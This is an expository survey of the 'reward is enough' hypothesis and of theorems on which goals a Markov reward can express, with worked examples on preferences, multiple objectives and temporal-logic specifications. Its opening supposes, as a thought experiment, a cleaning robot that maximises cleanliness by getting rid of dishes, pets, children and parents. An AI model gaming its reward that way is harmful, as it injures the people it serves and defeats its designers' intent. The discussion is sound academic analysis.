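Glukhov, who works at JPMorgan, points out that the kitchen robot could keep the kitchen clean by getting rid of everything that makes a mess, including the dishes, the pets, the children and their parents. The designer would have to add rules against this and check them again whenever the family got a new pet. Glukhov concludes that some of the robot's intelligence comes from the designer.

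Silver and colleagues say that a robot that maximises cleanliness must have all the abilities they list, including the ability to persuade children to make less mess. But if the robot removed the children instead, it wouldn't need to persuade them. Maximising a reward requires only the abilities that the most rewarding plan uses, and that plan may not be the one the designer imagined. This is a mistake in the example, but it isn't a good objection to the claim that reward is enough for intelligence, because a robot that outwitted a whole family would still be highly intelligent.

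The comparison with behaviourism has a clearer basis. Silver and colleagues say their view differs from behaviourism because a reinforcement learning agent can build and use internal states. Glukhov replies that Skinner did not deny internal states, and only thought them less important than an organism's genes and history. In the AIhub interview, Sutton answers that reinforcement learning researchers study what goes on inside the mind, whereas behaviourists avoided talking about it. That is true of the field, but Silver and colleagues deliberately say little in the 2021 paper about what goes on inside the agent.

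The resemblance matters most if the hypothesis shares the weakness Chomsky found in Skinner's theory, that a theorist could identify the reinforcer only after seeing the behaviour. The hypothesis avoids this problem for artificial agents, because an engineer chooses the reward in advance, but it may not avoid it for people. Sutton said in the same interview that "we don't know what our rewards are", so it is hard to see what behaviour would show that people are not maximising them.

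Glukhov also compares the hypothesis to economic man, the imaginary person in economics who always maximises wealth. Typical innovators can expect to gain little from their work, or even lose slightly, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Criminals often carry on even though legal work would earn them more over a lifetime. These cases show that people don't simply maximise money. A defender could say that innovators are also rewarded by a sense of calling, but without independent evidence of that reward, the hypothesis again risks fitting any behaviour. This objection doesn't affect the conjecture about learning, because that conjecture doesn't require people to maximise reward.

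Glukhov's boldest claim is that maximising reward can improve existing methods but can't invent new ones. His example is protecting a message from errors, which can be done by sending it several times. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 100 and each copy sent carries a penalty of 0.5. The chance of an error is one in ten with one copy and falls tenfold with each extra copy. The expected total penalty is then 10.5 with one copy, 2 with two, 1.6 with three and 2.01 with four. An agent could find by trial and error that three copies are best. But engineers have a much more efficient method called block coding, which adds a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can repair mistakes. Glukhov thinks no agent trained to maximise a single reward could come up with this.

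The example shows only that an agent can't discover block codes if all it can change is the number of copies. An agent that can combine operations in new ways can explore more possibilities. Later in 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor, based on AlphaZero, found ways to multiply certain grids of numbers with fewer multiplications than any known method. Its reward penalised each step. People had designed the search, as Roitblat would point out, but they had not supplied the methods it found.

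### Needing an ability and learning it

An ability can be valuable in an environment that gives an agent no practical way to learn it. Suppose a safe full of food has a ten-digit combination, and the agent gets a reward only when the door opens. An agent that tried one combination per second would need nearly 160 years on average, and each failure would rule out only one combination. Thorndike's cats had a milder version of this problem with the thumb latch, because reward can strengthen the right response only after the animal has made it.

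Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from much more than the reward itself. It can use its estimates of value to judge whether things are going well before any reward arrives, plan with a model of its environment, and watch others, such as someone opening the safe, which would be quicker than guessing.

All of these methods depend on regularities in the environment. Precup (2022) says in the lecture slides *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI* that an agent has nothing interesting to learn if every situation is completely different from every other. In a large environment, an agent also sees only a tiny fraction of what could happen, so it has to apply what it learned in one situation to others. The slides give the number of positions in Go as about 10¹⁷⁰. AlphaZero can have visited hardly any of them, so it must have found regularities that held across positions. Unlike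 agents in most environments, it also always faced an opponent about as good as itself, so it won often enough to learn something at every stage.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point to experiments in which reward-maximising agents developed their own systems of communication, with parts that combined to make new meanings. These experiments address an apparent difficulty in explaining language through reward, which is that the first word is useless if nobody else understands it. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and some use of language. But they doubt that it could account for the full complexity of human conversation, and they argue for several rewards at once.

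Even when an ability is learnable, the obvious reward may not be the best way to teach it. The forum post *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of a young songbird. A better song should bring more reward, so that the bird learns to sing well. But practising should be more rewarding when the song is bad, because that is when the bird needs practice most. In principle, a reward for good singing could teach the bird both to sing well and to practise, since practice leads to better songs later. However, the bird would have to look far enough ahead to see this, and a separate reward for practice may be much easier to learn from.

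Alexander (2021) asks about the ability to design reinforcement learning agents, which Silver and colleagues didn't discuss. People can do this, so a generally intelligent system should be able to as well, but it isn't obvious which environment would reward it. The pebble collector's environment might, since a second agent could collect more pebbles, but the collector would still have to discover how to build one.

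The difficulty of learning therefore counts against the conjecture but not against the hypothesis about understanding. It doesn't show that the conjecture is false, because Silver and colleagues claim only that powerful agents will succeed in practice, and the natural world has plenty of regularities. Their evidence is limited, though. Besides board games, they cite agents that learned to play Atari video games and robots that learned to grip objects, and acknowledge that these settings are far narrower than those animals face.

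### Interaction and goals

McGill University slides from a 2025 course on reinforcement learning describe the 2021 paper *Reward is Enough* as a thought experiment and suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title. According to the slides, the natural world is rich enough for the hypothesis, but most environments in reinforcement learning research are not.

The slides don't explain the new formulation or name their author. The introductory lecture of McGill University's *Reinforcement learning (COMP-579)* lists two instructors, Doina Precup and Isabeau Prémont-Schwarz, who divided the lectures between them. Precup, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, is the more likely author.

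The change would fit what Precup had said before. She told TNW in 2022 that the aim had been to test a hypothesis and consider it alongside other methods, and that it was "not clear at all" whether reinforcement learning would be the only technology to contribute to general intelligence. Some of her colleagues also had doubts, including Raia Hadsell, DeepMind's director of robotics, who said it was difficult to design a reward that would lead to general intelligence. In the abstract of *From Reinforcement Learning to AI*, a talk from the same year, Precup (2022) describes agents that learn continually from interaction to achieve goals, and calls rewards a way to specify those goals.

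If goals don't have to be rewards, a goal that no reward can represent is no longer a problem. On this version, the owner who refuses any risk of injury, no matter how many cans are collected, has a valid goal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) take a similar position. They call the belief that reward can express every goal one of the field's dogmas, but still want to study agents that pursue goals by interacting with an environment.

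However, the new formulation is easier to accuse of circularity. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it is hardly surprising that an intelligent system has goals, so most of the explanation has to come from interaction. Replacing the reward with a goal also doesn't make learning easier, because an agent with the goal of opening the safe still has ten billion combinations to try if it doesn't know the right one.

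## Which goals can be written as a reward: the theorems of 2021 to 2023

The case of the owner who won't accept any risk of injury for any number of cans refutes the claim that reward can express every goal. It doesn't show how common such exceptions are or what causes them. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers proved several theorems that largely answer both questions.

Sutton named the claim the reward hypothesis in 2004. As Bowling and colleagues quote it, the hypothesis is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives.

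Whether a goal can be written as a reward depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is one particular way of behaving, a designer can reward the agent for behaving that way. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this works for any policy that makes a fixed choice in each situation, and they consider the question trivial under this definition.

Some researchers prefer to treat a goal as a ranking of all the policies an agent might follow. A learner rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly as well as identify the best one. Many goals have no suitable reward under this stricter definition.

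Most of the theorems concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the most recent step. For example, a robot with a Markov reward might get 2 for picking up a can, no matter what it did beforehand.

### Either way round will do

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for Bob, a learner that maximises reward. Alice may think of the task as a set of acceptable policies. She may instead rank policies, for example as excellent, passable or terrible. Or she may rank histories, so that reaching the exit safely within thirty steps is best and reaching the halfway point within twenty is second best. Each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

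The simplest example has two states and two actions. Suppose a cleaning robot visits room A and then room B, and can vacuum or mop in each. Alice wants it to vacuum one room and mop the other, but doesn't mind which. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for vacuuming and mopping room A, and b₁ and b₂ the corresponding rewards for room B.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum A, mop B | Yes | a₁ + γb₂ |
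| Mop A, vacuum B | Yes | a₂ + γb₁ |
| Vacuum both | No | a₁ + γb₁ |
| Mop both | No | a₂ + γb₂ |

The two acceptable returns add up to a₁ + a₂ + γ(b₁ + b₂), and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger, so no choice of rewards works. For example, if Alice gives a reward of 1 for vacuuming A and 1 for mopping B, a robot that mops A and vacuums B gets 0, although she is happy with it. That is less than the 1 a robot gets for vacuuming both rooms, which she finds unacceptable.

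Abel and colleagues prove that changing the discount factor or the way the states connect doesn't help. The difficulty is that the reward in room B can't depend on what the robot did in room A. The same difficulty arises if Alice wants a robot on a grid to keep moving in one direction, whichever direction it picks.

A reward also can't capture Alice's goal if she cares what Bob would do in a room he never enters, because two policies that differ only in that room always earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies which produce the same histories are equally good. This seems reasonable for a cleaning robot, but less so for a bodyguard, whose client may care what he would do in an attack that never happens.

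### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a Markov reward for a task in a given environment, or reports that none exists. For each acceptable policy, it calculates how often, on average, the robot will take each action in each situation, giving less weight to later occasions. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards and adding them up gives the policy's value. Alice's requirements therefore become a list of equations and inequalities in which only the rewards are unknown, which can be solved by a standard method called linear programming.

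To keep the list short, the algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with their near neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single situation. This is enough because we can turn any unacceptable policy into the best policy by improving one situation at a time, and we must pass through a near neighbour on the way. The starting policy is therefore no better than that neighbour, which is worse than every acceptable policy.

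The algorithm is efficient, but it needs a complete description of the environment. This is a serious limitation, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two buildings but no single reward that works in both. The algorithm must also be free to use any numbers as rewards. If it can use only a few values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method always solves it quickly.

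The researchers tested random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. Under nearly all conditions, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The two-room task is therefore not a rare exception, although random sets of policies may not resemble people's goals.

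### Four conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues asked exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible history. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, it always produces the better lottery. A robot that performs poorly on its first morning because it is exploring can therefore still have the better policy.

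Four of their conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who set them out in the 1940s. The first, completeness, requires that in every pair of lotteries, either one is preferred or the two are ranked equally. A diner who is equally happy with soup or salad meets this condition, but a judge who can't say whether justice or mercy matters more in a case, and doesn't think they matter equally, violates it.

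Transitivity rules out going round in circles. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water.

Independence requires people to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common when choosing between them. For example, a family that prefers the beach to the museum should still plan for the beach if there is a one-in-three chance that a rail strike will keep them at home whatever they plan.

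Continuity requires that if a passenger likes window seats best, then aisle seats, then middle seats, some gamble between a window seat and a middle seat is exactly as good as a guaranteed aisle seat. The owner who refuses any risk of injury violates this condition. This owner prefers eleven cans to ten, and ten cans to an injury. But any chance of injury makes a gamble between eleven cans and an injury worse than a guaranteed ten cans. With no chance of injury, the gamble is better, so no probability makes the two equal.

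Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function whose average ranks the lotteries correctly. For an agent, the utility function assigns a number to each whole history, but it doesn't divide that number into rewards for the separate steps.

### A fifth condition, on delay

To get a reward for each step, Bowling and colleagues add a condition they call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same step, t, comes before either of two histories, A and B. The condition requires that this step multiply the difference in value between A and B by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. Since a preference doesn't come with numbers attached, they express this as a tie between two lotteries:

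| | With probability 1/(1 + γ) | With probability γ/(1 + γ) |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | t, then A | B |
| Second lottery | t, then B | A |

Suppose t is an hour in a queue, A is a concert and B is a film. If γ is 1, all the probabilities are one half. The first lottery offers the queue followed by the concert, or the film straight away. The second offers the queue followed by the film, or the concert straight away. Both give the same chances of queueing and of seeing each show, so someone who doesn't mind which show is delayed should find them equally good. If queueing halves the difference in value between the two shows, γ is 0.5, and the probabilities become two-thirds for queueing and one-third for seeing a show straight away.

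A first step can therefore shrink a preference about what comes next, but can't reverse it. Alice's two-room task violates this condition because she wants the robot to mop room B if it has vacuumed room A, and to vacuum room B if it has mopped room A. Whatever she would prefer for room B on its own, at least one of these first steps changes that preference.

The main theorem states that a preference satisfies all five conditions exactly when the utility u of every history can be built up from a reward and a discounted remainder:

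u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the first step, h is the rest of the history, and a history with no steps has utility 0.

The formula follows from the conditions in a few lines. The first four guarantee that a utility function exists, so let r(t) be the utility of step t on its own. Then use h as history A and the empty history as history B in the table above. The two lotteries tie, so their average utilities are equal. Multiplying both averages by 1 + γ(t) gives

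u(t, then h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

which is the formula. The researchers also provide a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

For example, suppose a robot goes down a corridor, picks up a can and returns to its charger, with the following rewards and discount factors.

| Step | Reward r | Factor γ |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −1 | 0.9 |
| Can | 3 | 0.5 |
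| Charger | 4 | 0 |

We work backwards from the end. The charger alone has a utility of 4. The can followed by the charger has a utility of 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, and the corridor, can and charger together have a utility of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. If the robot skips the can, the utility is −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. Picking up the can therefore adds 1 to the utility measured after the corridor (5 instead of 4) and 0.9 to the utility measured from its start (3.5 instead of 2.6), as the fifth condition requires.

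Because γ can vary from step to step, the theorem covers tasks that end, where γ is 0 at the last step, and tasks without discounting, where γ is always 1. It also covers tasks where γ varies in other ways.

The reward and the discount factor γ can also be calculated from preferences. If one can is worth 2 and two cans in a row are worth 3.8, then 2 + 2γ = 3.8, so γ is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that uses break-even points to measure the utilities, then does this calculation for every possible step.

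Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices often don't fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This is a good answer when people make mistakes that they would correct on reflection. It is less convincing for someone like the owner, who could understand the continuity condition and still reject it.

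### A reward that remembers

A goal that violates only the fifth condition can still have a reward, as long as the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is then the amount it adds to the utility so far:

reward for t after history h = u(h, then t) − u(h)

When we add these rewards up, every term cancels except the utility of the complete history. In the two-room task, the robot could get no reward in room A, then a reward of 1 in room B if it takes a different action from the one it took in room A. This construction needs only the first four conditions.

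Letting rewards depend on everything that has happened also makes the reward hypothesis much less interesting. Any goal with a utility function then automatically has a reward, so the hypothesis adds little to what von Neumann and Morgenstern had already proved.

In practice, a reward that depends on the whole history can require a lot of memory. If each step can turn out in 10 ways, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps, and each might need its own reward. An agent would almost never meet the same history twice, so it could learn little about which histories bring high reward unless they shared some simpler feature. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or designer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

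Many goals need far less than a full record. The two-room task needs only one bit, which stores whether the robot vacuumed or mopped room A. If the designer adds this bit to the robot's observations, an ordinary Markov reward works again. So whether a goal has a Markov reward depends partly on how the designer describes the situation. The negative results of Abel and colleagues apply once that description is fixed.

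In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) found that combining two goals can require memory even when neither goal needs it alone. Suppose someone can work or play each day. Playing brings a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 because future play matters little to them. Working brings a reward of 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives the following values.

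| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers, so they put off work again. They end up always playing, which is the worst plan of the four.

Pitis proved that, under some plausible requirements, no Markov reward can in general combine goals with different discount factors. The combined preference must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and preferences today about what to do tomorrow must match the preferences held tomorrow. Two options must also be equally good under the combined preference whenever they are equally good under every separate goal.

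The solution is to keep track of how far each goal has been discounted. After one day, play has half its original weight and work has 0.9 of it. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the person goes to work. This requires storing one extra number for each goal, which takes much less memory than a record of every day. But the first day's preferences then govern all later days, even if the person changes. Pitis suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade gradually.

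### Several aims, caution and keeping options open

The five conditions are exact, but it can be hard to tell whether a particular goal satisfies them. Skalse and Abate instead examined three familiar kinds of goal and found that Markov rewards can't express most goals of each kind.

The first kind combines several rewards. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the combined ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. The result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem on combining different people's preferences.

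Suppose a robot delivers parcels to two offices, and its owner judges it by whichever office gets fewer on average. Its possible policies deliver 10 parcels to the first office and none to the second, none to the first and 10 to the second, or 4 to each. The owner prefers the last. But a reward that weights the offices equally gives the lopsided policies 10 and the even one 8. If one office has more weight, the policy that favours it scores highest. Negative weights would put the even policy first, but they would penalise deliveries. The same theorem rules out a single reward for goals that put one reward strictly before another, count how many targets the agent meets, or maximise one reward while keeping another above a minimum.

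The second kind of goal involves caution. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 for certain, or a gamble with an even chance of 11 and of nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, but a cautious designer may prefer the certain 5. Economists represent this preference by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total reward. The certain 5 then scores 2.24, and the gamble scores 1.66 on average.

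A cautious agent's best choice can depend on what it has already earned. If it has earned 100, the safe option scores √105, or 10.25, while the gamble averages 10.27, so the agent should now gamble. A Markov reward must be the same in both cases unless the agent's situation includes its earnings.

Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this for any fixed discount factor of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards put all conceivable histories in the same order, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root or the logarithm of another's. The proof uses histories that may be impossible in a particular environment. If the agent never returns to the same place, its position can reveal its whole past, and a suitable reward may exist. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail,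 and the reward would not work in other environments.

The third kind of goal concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call these goals modal, and give the example of always being able to return to the start. A designer who knows the building can list the places from which a robot couldn't return and penalise it for entering them. But a corridor that is a trap in one building may have a second exit in another. Skalse and Abate proved that every modal goal can be written as a Markov reward in any given environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible. This matters because designers often use reinforcement learning when they don't know the environment in advance.

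### What memory can repair

Some of these goals become expressible once the reward can depend on the past, while others do not.

| Goal | Condition it violates | Does memory help? |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum one room and mop the other | Delay | Yes, one bit is enough |
| Combine work and play | Delay | Yes, one number per goal |
| Be cautious about total earnings | Delay | Yes, the running total |
| Raise the lower of two offices' averages | Independence | No |
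| Never risk an injury | Continuity | No |
| Respect values that nobody can compare | Completeness | No |

The first three violate only the Markov condition, because they can be represented by giving each whole history a number. The last two can't be represented by a single number at all. Any two numbers can be compared, so a single number can't represent values that can't be. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues warn that anyone who writes down a Markov reward has already assumed that such values don't exist. A single number also can't rank every combination of cans and injury risk if even the smallest difference in risk must outweigh any difference in cans. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that without continuity the rewards become lists of numbers, compared in order, but can still be Markov.

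The two offices are an intermediate case. The policies can be ranked by a number, the lower of the two offices' averages, but that number isn't the average of any utility assigned to single histories. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each week to choose which office gets all 10 deliveries. Each office then averages 5, which the owner prefers to 4 each, while always serving the same office scores 0. If the owner were averaging a utility over histories, tossing a coin between two policies could never be better than both of them. If the owner instead wanted the deliveries to be even within each week, a reward based on the week's deliveries would work.

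Modal goals don't appear in the table because they can satisfy all the conditions in any single environment. A longer memory wouldn't solve their problem, because even a complete record of where a robot went doesn't show whether a door it never tried would have opened.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that any numerical score for whole histories is equal to some function of a single Markov return, because the return can encode the whole history. Suppose there are nine possible steps, each with a different reward from 0 to 8, and γ is 0.1. A history with rewards of 3, 0 and 7 then has a return of 3.07, and every step can be read from the digits. The result helps to explain that Markov rewards are limited because the agent must maximise the average of the return itself, when the goal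 may be a complicated function of it.

More recent work studies goals that need some memory of the past but not a full record. Abel and Ho describe a 2025 method that can express goals such as keeping a return within a range. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts with preferences that may depend on the whole history. It gives conditions under which an agent can still evaluate its plans one step at a time, then reduces the history to a smaller summary.

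Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including Markov rewards, and checked, for each pair, whether one could express everything the other could. They found none that was both far more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods. Markov rewards are among the easier to optimise, and Abel and Ho think researchers have arguably chosen their assumptions about goals to keep value simple to calculate.

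## Stating goals in other terms than reward, 2020 to 2026

A designer whose goal doesn't fit a Markov reward can state it in another form, such as a list of numbers, a logical formula or ordinary prose. The designer can often convert this statement into a reward, usually by adding memory, but that reward may work only in a known environment or leave out part of the goal.

### Several rewards at once

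Vamplew and colleagues propose giving an agent a vector reward, with one number for each objective. A self-driving car might receive separate scores for travel time, energy use and harm. Silver and colleagues had argued in *Reward is Enough* that a single reward can represent several objectives as a weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues answer that an agent using fixed weights will never choose some sensible compromises, such as serving two offices equally when favouring one would deliver more parcels in total.

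The same problem arises when a delivery van can take three routes. Scored out of 10 for speed and for fuel saved, the motorway gets 9 and 1, the back roads 1 and 9, and the ring road 4 and 4. The manager prefers the ring road because it does tolerably well on both.

| Weight on speed | Weight on fuel | Motorway | Back roads | Ring road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
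| 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 4 |

The ring road scores 4 whatever the weights. The motorway scores higher when the weight on speed is above 0.375, and the back roads score higher when that weight is below 0.625. These ranges overlap, so no choice of weights gives the ring road the highest score.

As with the two offices, a single reward still works if the manager wants each trip to be balanced. The designer can record both scores during the trip and give the lower one as the reward at the end, which is 4 for the ring road and 1 for each of the others. The example is therefore an argument against fixed weights but not against using a single number. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with goals that put one objective strictly before another, which no single number can represent.

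Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate scores make an agent more adaptable. If fuel becomes expensive, an agent that stored both scores can change its route without new learning, like a rat that keeps separate values for food and water. Separate scores could also help people supervise the agent. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that scores the two separately can detect that the right trade-off is unknown, and ask someone or shut down safely.

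In a shorter version of their argument, Vamplew and colleagues call the single reward a special case, since one number is a list of length one. With a longer list, the agent still needs a rule for combining the scores before it can choose a route. Vamplew and colleagues call this rule a utility function, and the hard questions about priorities are now questions about that rule. The advantage is that people can inspect the rule and change it without retraining the agent from scratch.

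### Goals as formulas

Some goals are easier to state in logic than in numbers. Linear temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, including ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always". If A means that a robot is at its charger and B means that it is touching wet paint, "reach A, never touch B" becomes

◇A ∧ □¬B

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The similar formula (¬B) U A, in which U means "until", requires the robot to avoid the paint only until it reaches the charger. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a formula lets someone check a finished policy against the original requirement. With a hand-written reward, the designer has to hope that the reward and the requirement agree.

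A designer can write the same goal as a reward by using a reward machine, a reward function with a small memory. For this goal, the memory needs three states.

| Setting | Reward per step | What changes the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0 | Reaching A leads to "arrived", touching B to "failed" |
| Arrived | 1 | Touching B leads to "failed" |
| Failed | 0 | Nothing |

Over an endless run, the average reward per step is 1 if the robot reaches the charger and never touches the paint, and 0 otherwise. The expected average therefore equals the probability of success, so maximising the expected average also maximises the probability of success.

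The translation can fail if the robot discounts future reward. Suppose a safe corridor reaches the charger on the 20th step, while a short cut gets there on the first step but touches paint half the time. With γ at 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.9¹⁹ × 10, or 1.35, and the short cut is worth half of 10, or 5. The robot takes the short cut, although only the corridor is sure to satisfy the formula. Raising γ to 0.99 corrects this, with values of 8.3 and 5, but a corridor of 200 steps would bring the mistake back. Alur and colleagues proved that this problem has no general solution, even for the simpler goal of reaching A. For any discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, there are environments in which the policy that maximises it isn't the one most likely to reach A. A high enough γ works in any one environment, but how high depends on probabilities that the designer usually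 doesn't know.

Maximising average reward can also favour the wrong plan. Suppose a guard robot must keep returning to a door forever. One plan has a 90 per cent chance that the robot will visit the door at every step, and a 10 per cent chance that it will get stuck and never return. Another plan is certain to bring it back once every hundred steps. Only the second is sure to meet the requirement, but with a reward of 1 per visit it averages 0.01, against 0.9 for the first. The machine that sets the reward could instead give 1 at every step as long as the last visit was no more than a hundred steps ago, but this would fail in a larger building where returning takes longer. Alur and colleagues proved that no such machine works in every environment if its only input is whether the robot is at the door.

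They left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of places and actions could do better. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that it can. Their method translates any formula of this logic into a reward machine, and the policies that earn the highest long-run average reward are also the best at satisfying the formula. The translation doesn't depend on how likely each action is to succeed. They also showed that the reward needs memory. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit makes no difference to a long-run average, so under a reward without memory, a car that never visits earns as much as one that visits once.

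Even a correct translation can leave the robot with a goal that is very hard to learn. Suppose it can stay forever in either of two corridors. One has no wet paint, and in the other each step carries a one-in-a-million chance of touching some. In the second corridor the robot is certain to touch paint eventually, yet it has a 37 per cent chance of taking a million steps without doing so. Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee to learn such goals nearly perfectly within a number of mistakes fixed in advance. Yang, Littman and Carbin reached a similar result for the number of samples an algorithm needs in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021). Adding a deadline, such as avoiding paint for the next thousand steps, makes such guarantees possible. Discounting does too, because it makes the distant future nearly irrelevant, but for the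 same reason a discounted reward can't express "never".

### Values without a common scale

A formula still assumes that the policy more likely to succeed is the better one. The philosopher Ruth Chang questions whether people can always rank what they care about. Abel and colleagues quote her remark that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, but only greater "in some respect, such as mass or length." Asking whether a walk on the beach is better than breakfast may be similarly incomplete until someone says what the comparison is for. With such cases in mind, Abel and colleagues warned that a Markov reward can't represent values that nobody can compare.

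Chang has used small improvements to argue against giving the same number to options that seem impossible to rank. Suppose someone is choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician, and thinks neither career better. If the two were exactly equal, say both worth 5, a slightly higher salary might raise law to 5.1, and the person would have to prefer it. But the person may still think neither is better, in which case the careers weren't equal. Chang concludes that such careers are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. That is a milder claim than saying that nobody can compare them, but a single number can't represent this relation either.

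A list of numbers can represent preferences in which a raise improves a law job without making it better than a music job. Suppose the law job scores 6 for security and 3 for fulfilment, the music job scores 3 and 6, and the law job with a raise scores 6.1 and 3. If one option is better only when it scores at least as high on both and higher on one, the better-paid law job is better than the original but not better than music. This is a vector reward with no rule for combining the numbers. An agent with such a goal will sometimes have to pick arbitrarily, and it needs some memory to avoid swapping the better-paid law job for music and then music for the original law job.

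Defenders of reward can reply that scarcity forces people to use a common scale whether they believe in one or not. A government with a fixed budget has to choose between hospitals and forests, and each choice implies a rate of exchange between them. Suppose it approves a project that saves one life but clears ten hectares of forest, and rejects another that would save one life and clear only two. If it swapped the projects, it would save as many lives and keep eight more hectares. A government that wants to avoid such waste has to use roughly the same rate in every decision, so it might as well state that rate explicitly.

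This argument is good when there are many small choices to trade against one another, but weaker for someone choosing one career, who has nothing to trade. Vamplew and colleagues accept that part of the brain may represent different goods in a common currency, but note that the exchange rate between food and drink changes with hunger and thirst. A defender can include hunger and thirst in the reward, as Keramati and Gutkin's drive does, so this shows only that the scale isn't fixed.

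A limit on risk is harder to express as a reward. If the owner of the can-collecting robot refused any risk of injury, the robot could never go out, so the owner might accept one injury in a million trips. Suppose that doubling this limit would bring in five more cans a year in one building and fifty more in another. An economist could treat these figures as the exchange rate between cans and safety in each building, but the owner set the same limit in both and never chose a rate. A reward based on one building's rate would make the robot too careful or too careless in the other. Scarcity does force the owner to make a trade-off, but the owner can make it by setting a limit, and no single exchange rate reproduces that limit everywhere.

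### Preferences about propositions

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, accepts that a rational agent can assign numbers to what it wants, but questions what those numbers are assigned to. Demski criticises what the paper calls "reductive utility", the view that an agent's preferences are a function that takes a complete description of the physical world and returns a number, and that a computer program could in principle calculate this function. But people care about things like friends and forests, and nobody has ever considered a complete description of the world.

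Demski prefers a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. Here the agent has a probability P and a desirability V for each proposition, such as "the picnic goes ahead". If two propositions can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" must be their weighted average:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose a dry picnic has a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of 8, and a wet one has a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 0. The picnic's desirability is then 4.8 ÷ 0.8, or 6. One could divide "dry picnic" further, into picnics with and without wasps, but the framework does not require dividing until one reaches fully described worlds.

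An agent can pursue some goals that no program can score. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button at some time in an endless future. A program that examines the future day by day can confirm that someone has pressed the button, but it can never confirm that nobody will, so it can't calculate the utility of every possible world. The agent can still judge how likely a press is and act on that. A sceptic may doubt that a theory of agents needs such goals when researchers still have much to learn about simpler goals.

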